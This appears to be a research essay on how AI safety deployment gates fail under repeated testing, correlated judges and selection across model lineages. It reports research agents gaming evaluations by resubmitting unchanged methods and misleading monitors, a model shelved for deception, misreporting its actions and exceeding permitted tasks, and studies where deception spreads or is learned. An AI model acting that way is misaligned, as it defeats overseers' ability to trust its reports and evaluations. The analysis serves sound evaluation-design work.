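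When safety scores tend to rise with refusals, a developer who picks the highest-scoring candidate that passes a limit on refusals is likely to pick one that only just passed. In a week-long run on a 72-billion-parameter model, agents had to improve safety without making the model refuse many more harmless requests. A method failed if the whole confidence interval for its refusal measure was above 1.005. The winner's interval began at 1.004, so it passed by 0.001. Chen and colleagues note that this verdict carries real measurement noise.

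### Resubmitting the same system

A developer can also retest an unchanged system and pass by luck. In the running example, an unsafe system passes the evaluation 20% of the time. Suppose that errors on separate runs are independent and that the gate accepts the best of three runs. An unsafe system has a 49% chance of passing at least once. The gate releases 98 unsafe systems instead of 40, and they make up 11% of all releases instead of 5.3%.

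The harm comes from how the gate uses the three runs, not from running the test more often. If it requires a candidate to pass at least two of the three, it releases only 21 unsafe systems, or 2.6% of releases. It also releases 778 of the 800 safe ones, compared with 720 when it runs the evaluation once. Repeated testing therefore makes the gate better if it counts every run and worse if it counts only the best one. (If the unsafe systems that pass are persistent misses, it makes no difference to them either way.)

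Some of the automated researchers tried this. Chen and colleagues used two sets of monitors to look for cheating. Before training began, one monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and approved a method only if it used no benchmark data, no larger model and no answers written by the agent itself. A second monitor compared the code with the agent's written description. The evaluator scored only approved methods, and any change to the code required new approval. The operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden benchmark.

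After each run, another monitor reviewed the full record of the agent's work, including its written reasoning. It split the record into parts, rated how suspicious each part was from 1 to 5, and flagged the record if any part scored 4 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged records in full to check whether the agent had cheated.

They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The other cases involved attempts to mislead the reviewer or training data that imitated a benchmark, and a few records fell into more than one category. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for its fault, and none became the winning method.

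The 2.4% covers every kind of cheating, and resubmission alone accounts for 1.6%. Both figures include only what the monitors caught. Many of the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that pursued a high score more aggressively might hide its reruns or tamper with the scoring. An evaluator can easily deal with resubmission by recording every submission and averaging the scores of identical ones, because the agent then gains nothing from another try.

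### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI had to choose between discarding and revising a failed model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to carry out. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing The New York Times, also attributes the cancellation to safety standards.

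Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in one respect, becoming less "lazy", or less likely to slack off when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. Fixing one fault can therefore make another worse, as happened when the automated researchers' methods blocked jailbreaks by refusing harmless requests. A developer that reruns only the failed test would not notice that the other fault had worsened.

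OpenAI reportedly intended to keep training the same base model instead of discarding it, which would be revision rather than resampling. A later pass could be less informative if the new training closely resembled the failed tests, because the model could learn to behave well mainly in those situations. Training it to report its actions honestly across many kinds of work could repair the fault.

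In November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after a pause prompted by security incidents, and had cut off those systems' internet access. The article describes the new model's gains in professional work but doesn't give its results on the kinds of test that GPT-6.1 had failed, or say whether the two models share a base. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the earlier faults, an outsider would need to know how GPT-6.2 performed on tests that the company hadn't used while developing it, and how many versions the company had tried before that one passed.

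## Which unsafe systems remain after many rounds of screening?

A developer may also test the same candidates several times without revising them, and release only those that pass every round. This removes fewer unsafe systems if those that pass one round by mistake are likely to pass the others too.

### Three pools with the same first round

In the running example, 40 unsafe and 720 safe systems pass the first round. At least three different pools of unsafe systems would produce this result.

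- *Equal chances*: every unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- *Two groups*: the evaluation always catches 100 of the unsafe systems, and it has a 60% chance of catching each of the other 100 in any round.
- *Persistent misses*: the evaluation always catches 160 of the unsafe systems and never catches the other 40.

Suppose safe systems in all three pools have a 10% chance of failing each round. The table shows the expected number of unsafe systems left, with their share of all remaining systems in brackets.

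| Rounds passed | Safe systems left | Unsafe left: equal chances | Unsafe left: two groups | Unsafe left: persistent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 40 (5.3%) | 40 (5.3%) | 40 (5.3%) |
| 2 | 648 | 8 (1.2%) | 16 (2.4%) | 40 (5.8%) |
| 3 | 583 | 1.6 (0.27%) | 6.4 (1.1%) | 40 (6.4%) |
| 4 | 525 | 0.3 (0.06%) | 2.6 (0.49%) | 40 (7.1%) |
| 5 | 472 | 0.06 (0.01%) | 1.0 (0.22%) | 40 (7.8%) |

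With persistent misses, the unsafe share rises because false alarms keep removing safe systems while all 40 unsafe ones stay. The remaining unsafe systems always pass and the safe ones pass 90% of the time, so each further pass is slight evidence that a system is unsafe, multiplying the odds by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. In any pool, another round lowers the unsafe share only if the remaining unsafe systems fail more often than the safe ones.

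False alarms may be persistent too. If a safe system that passed once always passes again, 720 safe systems remain after every round and the share in the last column stays at 5.3%, so the extra rounds have no effect.

### Why the detection rate falls

Let m be the probability that a particular unsafe system passes one round. This probability can differ from system to system. If the rounds are independent for any given system, that system passes k rounds with probability m^k. With U unsafe and S safe candidates at the start and a false alarm rate of f, the result is

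unsafe share after k rounds = U × E[m^k] / (U × E[m^k] + S × (1 − f)^k)

where E[ ] means the average over all the unsafe candidates. After one round, only the average of m matters, and it is 0.2 in all three pools. After two rounds the average of m² matters, and this is 0.04 with equal chances, 0.08 with two groups and 0.2 with persistent misses.

The miss rate in the second round, among the unsafe systems that passed the first, is E[m²] / E[m]. The variance of m is E[m²] − E[m]², so we can write this as

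miss rate in round two = E[m] + Var(m) / E[m]

A variance can't be negative, so the detection rate in the second round is never higher than in the first. The two rates are equal only if every unsafe system is equally easy to catch. The detection rate drops from 80% to 60% with two groups, where the variance is 0.04, and to zero with persistent misses, where the variance is 0.16. The rate can't rise in later rounds, because each round removes mostly the systems that are easiest to catch.

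*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves the same result for software testing, with faults in a program in place of unsafe systems. If testers apply the same procedure twice and assume that the two runs miss faults independently, they will overestimate how many faults they find, unless all faults are equally hard for that procedure to find. Littlewood and colleagues were certain that no real procedure meets that condition.

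Safety audits don't seem equally likely to catch every hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, the agent using only chat identified one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but another in only 17 of 64. Suppose a gate used this agent, and half of the unsafe candidates were as easy to catch as the first behaviour and half as hard as the second. The gate would catch 60% of them in the first round, 32% of the remainder in the second and 27% of those still left in the third. A developer who measured the 60% on fresh candidates and applied it to every round would expect 6% of the unsafe systems to pass all three, but 20% would pass.

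The systems that remain may also be worse than the ones removed. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the evaluation catches 95% of the 100 marginal systems and 65% of the 100 dangerous ones. After three rounds, about four unsafe systems are left, and nearly all of them are dangerous. The gate has still prevented a lot of harm, but releasing one of the remaining unsafe systems does more damage on average than releasing one of the original 200. If the detection rates are reversed, the four that remain are nearly all marginal.

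### Mixed populations and burn-in

Demographers study the same effect in death rates. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, consider a population made up of a frail group and a robust group, each with a constant death rate. The frail die sooner, so the robust make up a growing share of the survivors, and the population's death rate falls towards theirs. In one example, 80% of the population is frail at the start, with a death rate of 0.06 per unit of time, and 20% is robust, with a rate of 0.01. The population's rate falls from 0.05 to about 0.014 after 75 units of time, although no individual's risk has changed.

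One of Vaupel and Yashin's examples is released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This decline could occur without anyone gradually reforming if some had reformed completely before release and others never would, because those who reoffend leave the group. Similarly, a pool of candidates that fails less often in each round isn't necessarily safe, because the evaluation may have removed the unsafe systems it can catch and left the ones it can't. Systems that the evaluation always misses fit what Vaupel and Yashin call the mover-stayer model, in which one group is immune to the event, in this case being caught.

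Manufacturers use this kind of selection on purpose in *burn-in*, where they run new components before shipping them so that the weak ones fail in the factory. *Burn-In* (Block and Savits, 1997) surveys research on the method, emphasising mixtures of different components and criteria for choosing the best amount of burn-in. Burn-in works because a component that survives hard use in the factory is likely to survive it elsewhere, but an AI system that survives repeated evaluation has shown only that it can pass the evaluation. Repeated evaluation works much like burn-in if the most dangerous systems are the easiest to catch, but if they are the best at recognising tests, it selects for that ability instead of safety.

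Inspectors also have to choose which items to retest. *Repetitive Testing Strategies When the Testing Process Is Imperfect* compares retesting accepted items, which improves the quality of what is shipped, with retesting rejected items, which saves good items from being scrapped. The better choice for a deployment gate depends on the pool of systems. Suppose the developer in the running example has two options. It can retest the 760 systems that passed and release only those that pass again, or it can retest the 240 that failed and release any that now pass along with the 760.

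| Pool | Retest those that passed | Retest those that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 8 unsafe and 648 safe released (1.2% unsafe) | 72 unsafe and 792 safe released (8.3% unsafe) |
| Persistent misses | 40 unsafe and 648 safe released (5.8% unsafe) | 40 unsafe and 792 safe released (4.8% unsafe) |

Retesting the systems that passed removes most of the unsafe ones if every unsafe system has the same chance of being caught on each test. But if the test misses the same unsafe systems every time, retesting the systems that failed is better, because it allows 72 more safe systems to pass and no more unsafe ones.

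### Adding a different test

A different evaluation might help when repeating the same one doesn't. Suppose two tests each miss 40 of the 200 unsafe systems and fail 10% of the safe ones, and a candidate has to pass both. As with two runs of one test, 8 unsafe systems pass both if the misses are independent, and 40 do if both tests miss the same systems.

Littlewood and colleagues give the general rule. If m_A and m_B are the probabilities that tests A and B miss a particular unsafe system, then the average probability that both miss is

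E[m_A × m_B] = E[m_A] × E[m_B] + Cov(m_A, m_B)

The covariance is positive if the systems that are hard for A to catch also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, fewer unsafe systems pass both tests than if the tests were independent. For two tests that each miss 20% of unsafe systems, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16 × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table assumes that the tests' false alarms are independent, so 648 safe systems pass both.

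| Overlap between the misses | Correlation | Unsafe systems that pass both | Unsafe share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| As expected by chance | 0 | 8 | 1.2% |
| Half of each test's misses | 0.375 | 20 | 3.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 40 | 5.8% |

Adding a weaker but different test can therefore catch more of the remaining unsafe systems than repeating a strong one. Suppose the first test detects 80% of unsafe systems but misses the same 40 every time. Running it again catches none of those 40, while a different test that detects only half of unsafe systems would catch about 20 of them if its misses are independent of the first test's.

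Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, reach a similar conclusion about methods for making AI systems safe. In their example, ten safety methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and disaster occurs only if all ten fail. The chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they always coincide. Even a 1% chance that something defeats all ten methods at once would make the overall risk about 1%. They compared seven methods with seven possible causes of failure and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of those causes. They recommend that researchers often give priority to methods that fail for different reasons, even if these fail more often. Their analysis excludes safety evaluations, so it doesn't show how much evaluations share causes of failure.

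Building two tests separately doesn't guarantee that they will miss different things. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of the same program written by separate teams would fail independently, as software engineers had once hoped. According to Littlewood and colleagues, failures in this experiment and others tended to be highly dependent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for every team.

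### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Several recent studies have measured how far the errors of AI judges coincide. They often report an *effective number* of judges, which is the number of independent judges that would give equally precise results on average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The divisor is the same design effect that applies to related prompts. As n grows, the effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind soon helps very little.

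In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. For a gate that requires every judge to agree, the most relevant figure is the accuracy of unanimous answers, which was 90.9% instead of the 99.99% expected with independent errors. However, Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers.

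Errors can be more strongly correlated among better judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For ten judges based on weaker, openly available models, the correlation was 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

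On a set of safety comparisons, the three frontier judges had an average accuracy of 71% and an error correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, which was less accurate than the average judge alone. On the same set, adding five weaker judges to a panel of six frontier models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3%, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. On the general benchmark, though, the three frontier judges alone were slightly more accurate than the mixed panel.

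It is less clear which differences between judges matter most. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so switching to another family helped more than writing another prompt. Hossain and colleagues found a similar advantage on one dataset but not on their main benchmark, where judges from the same family were, if anything, slightly less correlated than those from different families.

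These correlations are for individual judgements and include false alarms as well as misses, so two complete safety evaluations may not have the same correlation. But if the two tests in the running example had a correlation of 0.56, about 26 unsafe systems would pass both, instead of 8.

### How a developer could tell the pools apart

The number of systems that fail a second round depends on how the evaluation misses unsafe ones. If every unsafe system has the same chance of being missed, 104 of the 760 systems that passed the first round would fail the second. If there are two groups with different chances, 96 would fail. If the evaluation misses the same unsafe systems every time, only 72 would fail, all of them safe. A developer who takes a low failure rate as a sign that few unsafe systems are left would therefore be most reassured when the evaluation can't detect any of the remaining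 ones.

To interpret these counts, the developer has to know how often safe systems that passed once fail the next time. It also needs many candidates. If only ten systems enter the second round, the expected number of failures is 1.4 with equal chances, 1.3 with two groups and 0.9 with persistent misses. These numbers are too close for the developer to tell which case applies.

Repeated runs on planted unsafe models are more informative, because the developer knows that every pass is a mistake. Suppose the developer runs the evaluation 16 times on each model. With equal chances, the evaluation would catch each model in about 13 runs. With two groups, it would catch half of the models every time and the others in about 10 runs. With persistent misses, it would never catch a fifth of the models. Vaupel and Yashin describe a similar problem in medicine, where researchers record how many vaccinated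 people fall ill over time to estimate what share are protected.

The developer can run two different tests on the same planted models and count how many pass both. If each test misses 20% of the models and the misses are independent, about 4% should pass both. If none do, the developer needs to have tested at least 74 planted models to say with 95% confidence that the true share is below 4%. To save effort, it can run the second test only on the planted models that pass the first. The share of these that the second test catches is the detection rate that matters for the gate.

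The average correlation between judges can be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which errors the judges share, and choosing how to combine the votes before applying the method to new data.

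Without planted models, a developer might estimate how many unsafe systems remain by checking how many of the same ones two tests find. If each test finds 160 and 128 of these are found by both, the second test has found 80% of the systems that the first one found. Assuming that it also finds 80% of all unsafe systems, there are 160/0.8, or 200, in total. But if both tests find the same 160 and miss the same 40, the estimate is 160, and the developer wrongly concludes that none remain. The developer also needs some way to confirm which of the systems that failed were really unsafe.

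Planted models avoid that problem only if they have the same kinds of fault as real systems. For example, a developer worried about systems that recognise tests would need to plant models that behave well whenever they recognise the evaluation, then check whether another test detects them.

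## What happens when later systems are built from those that passed?

Screening the same pool again can only remove systems, but developers also build new systems from the ones that passed. They can start from a passing system's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), train on its outputs, or reuse the methods that produced it. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, held more than three million models by 2026, most of them made by further training, imitating or merging a few foundation models. Successors can also inherit what a parent learned, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares to Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of acquired traits.

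Wrongly clearing one unsafe system can therefore lead to more unsafe systems later. Suppose that the 40 unsafe systems that pass in the running example would pass every time they were tested. If developers test the same pool ten times, 40 unsafe and about 279 safe systems remain. If they instead refill the pool to 1,000 after every round with copies of the systems that passed, it contains about 125 unsafe systems after ten rounds. The unsafe share is 12.5% in both cases, but copying about triples the number of unsafe systems.

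### The condition for a trait to spread

A trait becomes more common over the generations if systems differ in it, successors inherit it, and systems that have it get more successors. Suppose 1% of systems can recognise tests, and this ability gives each of them two successors while every other system gets one. If successors always inherit the ability, the ratio of systems with it to systems without it doubles each generation, and after seven generations 56% of systems have it.

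The general rule is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let f be the number of successors a system gets and z the amount of some trait it has. From one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(f, z) / average f + average difference between successor and parent

where the last average counts every successor once. The covariance is positive when systems with more of the trait get more successors. In the example it is 0.0099 and the average number of successors is 1.01, so the share with the ability rises by 0.98 percentage points in the first generation, from 1% to 1.98%. The last term is zero because successors inherit the ability exactly.

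When a developer builds on its best-scoring models, systems with higher test scores have more successors. If the number of successors increases linearly with the score, selection shifts every inherited trait that correlates with the score, upward if the correlation is positive and downward if it is negative, even if the trait has nothing to do with safety. For example, if the score is the sum of true safety and skill at looking safe, and these vary equally and independently, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the score. Both then rise at the same rate, so only half of any improvement in the score comes from true safety.

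An imperfect correlation between score and safety is enough for misleading traits to spread, but doesn't by itself make systems less safe on average. Average safety falls only if safer systems get fewer successors, or if the changes between parent and successor reduce safety more than selection increases it.

### A simulation of beliefs that look good

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studied this process in populations of imaginary models. Each model holds a fixed number of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal a (how good it looks to the evaluator) and a true value v (its real effect on the world). Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of those beliefs. True value doesn't directly affect a model's chance of becoming a parent, which is proportional to e^(β × score),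 so β sets how strongly reproduction depends on the test.

A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm (a > 0 and v < 0). In the basic version, both numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ between them. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

which is 25% when ρ is 0, 17% when it is 0.5, and zero when it is 1.

The simulation has five levels of complexity. At the simplest, successors are exact copies of their parents, and Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting. With no correlation between signal and value, deceptive beliefs ended at an average share of 34.7%. With perfect correlation, there were none at the start or the end.

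The rise from 25% to 34.7% mostly reflects selection replacing harmful beliefs that looked bad with harmful beliefs that looked good. About half of all beliefs were probably still harmful at the end. With no correlation between the signal and true value, selecting on the signal should not systematically change true value, and average true value ended at −0.028 ± 0.120, indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator who kept using the same test would see fewer signs of harmful beliefs even though they were about as common as before.

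Increasing β brought populations to their final state sooner but hardly changed that state. Varying β and ρ together at the next level gave broadly similar results, with weak evidence that strong selection lowers true value when ρ is below 0.6.

At the third level, beliefs come from three clusters. Benign beliefs have high signal and high value, neutral ones are slightly positive on both, and deceptive ones have high signal and negative value. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final deceptive share was 31.8%. Eicher calls this troubling, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 31.8% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from. The other clusters contain many such beliefs, because the neutral cluster is centred on a value of only 0.1 and a large share of its beliefs are therefore slightly harmful.

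A fair comparison needs the starting share on the second measure, which depends on how spread out the clusters are. That share is 23% to 26% if the benign and neutral clusters are equally large, signal and value are independent within each cluster, and the standard deviations are between 0.3 and 1. Under those assumptions, the deceptive share would have risen from about a quarter to a little under a third, rather than tripling.

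At the fourth level, successors are no longer exact copies, because random mutation replaces some of their beliefs with new ones. Under the strongest selection, mutation raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with the score. With mutation, it was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest. Selection alone can only choose among the models present at the start, but mutation keeps adding new beliefs that look better, and in this population many of those were no better in fact. A developer in the same position would see its safety results improve with every generation while the risk stayed the same.

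### Updating the tests

Developers can change their tests, and at the last level of the simulation the evaluator can adapt too. Eicher tried replacing redundant questions with new ones aimed, for example, at deceptive beliefs that had become common. On its own, this lowered average true value by 0.060 from the baseline, perhaps because it disrupted the population before the models had adapted. Improving detection, by letting the correlation between signal and value rise over time, cut the deceptive share by 0.044. It also lowered test scores, and its gain in true value was too uncertain to count as a finding.

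Changing the tests, improving detection and allowing mutation together worked best. True value was 0.122 higher than in the baseline and the deceptive share was 0.087 lower. Eicher claims in the conclusion that scores improved too, but the reported change is −0.006 and isn't statistically significant. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so mutation and better detection might have done as well without any change to the tests. The simulation also assumes better detection by raising the correlation directly, whereas a real evaluator would have to find out how to raise it.

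Regularly adding new tests can limit the buildup of inherited faults. Suppose each new system has a 1% chance of acquiring a fault that the current test never catches, and also inherits any such fault from its parent. After 10 generations, 9.6% of passing systems have one, and after 50 generations, 39% do. If the developer instead adds a new test every fifth generation that catches half of the systems with hidden faults, the share eventually stays between about 5% just after a new test and 10% just before the next one.

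That result requires each new test to catch half of the faults that all the earlier tests missed. As with repeated screening, the remaining faults are likely to be the hardest to find, so continuing to catch half would require each test to be better than the last. Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind would not stop the share from rising.

Developers can also make their existing test more precise by running it several times and averaging the results. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a program revised an AI agent's instructions for up to eight rounds, keeping the best version. Averaging 16 test runs per candidate instead of using one raised the mean final score over 16 repetitions from 61.4% to 64.4%. The scores measured capability, but noise weakens selection for safety in the same way. Reducing noise strengthens selection for whatever the test measures, so if the score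 partly reflects skill at looking safe, that skill will also spread faster.

*Selection Is Not Learning* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate between training rounds for language models that generate their own training tasks. Earlier systems of this type passed every update on to the next round. Yang and colleagues freeze the updated model, test it on fresh questions, and keep the old model if the new one does no better. This stops later models from inheriting improvements that existed only on the old questions. Their full method, which also reuses stored experience, raised the average mathematics score by 5.3% relative to the strongest rival.

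### When deceiving the evaluator pays

In the simulation, deceptive beliefs spread without any model trying to deceive. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AI systems that design their own successors. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and humans decide how much computing power its descendants get, which Harris calls the program's fitness. The programs form an endless tree because a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

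Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a program can design successors worse than itself. Harris therefore adds a condition called *η-locking*. Every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy that is exactly as fit as itself and makes only more locked copies. A good design can then never disappear. If fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness any program in the tree can reach, because locked copies of the best designs outgrow less fit programs.

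Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. The two parts can occur in any combination of levels, and successors inherit them separately. Fitness is highest only when both are at their maximum, so the population converges on programs that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

For example, suppose capability is worth up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 3. A fully capable honest program has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceptive one has 13. The deceptive lineage grows 1.3 times as fast, so after ten generations its size relative to the honest one has increased almost 14-fold. If deception were worth only 0.1 units, its relative size would take about 70 generations to double, but the eventual outcome would be the same.

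The result depends on the assumption that deception increases fitness. If evaluators catch deception often enough and punish it heavily enough that a deceptive program loses more computing power than it gains, honesty becomes the fittest strategy and, by the same theorem, takes over. The theorem doesn't establish which case is realistic. Harris also lists what the model omits, including communication between AIs and any human response to what the AIs do. That response could matter a great deal, because an evaluator who discovers one deceptive lineage can change how all of them are judged.

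Harris suggests reducing selection for deception by basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the task. Another difficulty for deployment gates is that nobody has a computational task that shows whether a system will be safe in use. If developers used only objective measures of capability to choose which systems to build on, they would stop rewarding systems for being safe as well as for fooling people.

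A high average fitness would not be enough either. Harris points out that if one program of very low fitness could cause a catastrophe, expected harm could be unlimited even when almost every program is close to the maximum fitness. That program would only have to appear once to cause the harm, even if it left no descendants.

### Agents that rewrite their own strategy

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines how real language models behave when deception may benefit them. Two AI agents compete for a contract, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between them. Each agent has a private profile of its true costs and abilities that the client can't see. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compares the agents' statements with their profiles and counts the false claims.

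The 50 scenarios create a temptation to lie. In one, the client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days, and the other can meet the deadline but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly offer both.

Ying and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, act as bidders. After a session, the agent reviewed what had happened and why it had won or lost, then rewrote its written strategy. Its weights stayed the same. The table shows the average over the six models when their instructions did not mention deception.

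| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns with a false claim | 48% | 63% |

All four measures rose for every model, but most of the deception was there from the start. The size of the change is also doubtful, because the comparison may mix two formats or contain an error. The "before" figures are identical to the results for sessions in which each bidder sent a single message. In those sessions, the opposing bidder also won at most 8% of contracts, although the client had to name one of the two as the winner. And with one message per session, the shares of turns and sessions containing a false claim should be equal, but they are 48% and 88%.

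Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty or deception before the agents rewrote their strategies. They then tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contract using strategies steered towards deception, while Qwen won 67% using one steered towards honesty. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better to new situations. But the gap for Qwen is three scenarios out of nine, and the honest strategy still did far better than the original agents, which won 11% to 22%.

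The paper describes deception as evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rival strategy could displace it. One rewrite by one agent can't establish that, because it involves no population or successive generations. The client also couldn't check claims or remember which bidders had lied, while developers running a deployment gate can inspect the system and its record. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that an agent may learn to make more false claims when whoever judges it can't verify them.

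### Inheritance in real models

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how several generations of OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". During training, a reward meant to encourage that personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

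The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI explains that training can reinforce a rewarded tic if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data, and it found many mentions of goblins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

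Here a rewarded trait passed to later models, though the reward came from training and not from a gate that chose between finished systems. The case also shows that developers can interrupt the process. They noticed the goblins because users and employees could see them in ordinary answers, and they could filter the data by searching for a few words. That kind of search would not work for a fault that appears only when the model detects no signs of testing.

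Filtering may fail even when developers know what they are looking for. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told one model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase texts on other subjects. Training a second model on the paraphrases increased its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The increase occurred even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal, so reading them would not have revealed the preference.

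Researchers disagree about how widely this effect, called *subliminal learning*, occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect is less of a risk for developers who train all of a model's weights. The same paper notes that earlier researchers reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI hasn't described in detail.

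The traits that developers select for may also be less heritable than the theory assumes. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), AI agents designed training algorithms over many rounds, keeping three parents in each. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring parent didn't lead to the best descendant. When parents from the same round were compared in pairs, the lower-scoring parent led to the better descendant in 26 of 50 pairs, about the rate expected by chance. Selection on a score has little lasting effect if the score predicts so little about later generations. However, these parents had all survived an earlier cut, which makes it harder to see what the score predicts, and the score measured capability, not safety.

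The algorithm designers kept several parents on purpose, and developers of frontier models have even more freedom. They can reject a high scorer because its transcripts look odd, or build on a lower scorer with a good record in use. The formula for reproduction in Eicher's simulation doesn't include such judgements. Developers' choices weaken selection for looking safe if their other information tracks true safety better than the test does, but not if it consists mostly of capability results and commercial pressure.

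### What would confirm or refute the effect

None of this evidence comes from a real lineage in which a developer used a safety test to choose which versions to build on, and their successors got better at the test without getting safer. To look for such a lineage, a developer would need to archive every version it considered building on, including those it rejected. It would also need a second measure of safety that it had not used in choosing, such as behaviour in real use or a test built later from newly discovered failures. A version's *gap* is the difference between how safe it looks on the original test and on the second measure.

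The developer should start by rerunning the original test, to correct for lucky first scores. If the differences in gap between versions of the same generation then disappear, there is nothing for successors to inherit. If they persist, the developer should build successors in the same way from a version with a large gap and one with a small gap, and compare the successors' gaps. If gaps aren't heritable and the developer repeats this for 20 pairs, the successor of the large-gap parent will have the larger gap in about half of them, and the chance of this happening in 15 or more is only 2%.

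Comparing versions from the same generation matters because later models are also more capable, and may recognise more tests for that reason alone. A gap that grew from one generation to the next would therefore not be enough to show that selection caused the growth. Frontier developers have too few models for 20 such comparisons, but researchers could run the experiment on small models. They could start two lineages from the same model, choose parents by safety score in one and at random in the other, and measure both on an unseen test after several generations. If selection favours looking safe, the gap will grow faster in the lineage chosen by score. If that lineage improves as much on the unseen test as on the one used to select it, selection was favouring real safety.

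## How can a long series of updates be approved without errors accumulating?

Developers keep retraining models, editing instructions, adding tools and adjusting safeguards after release, and each change needs another decision. Suppose each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing its test. If a developer proposes 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

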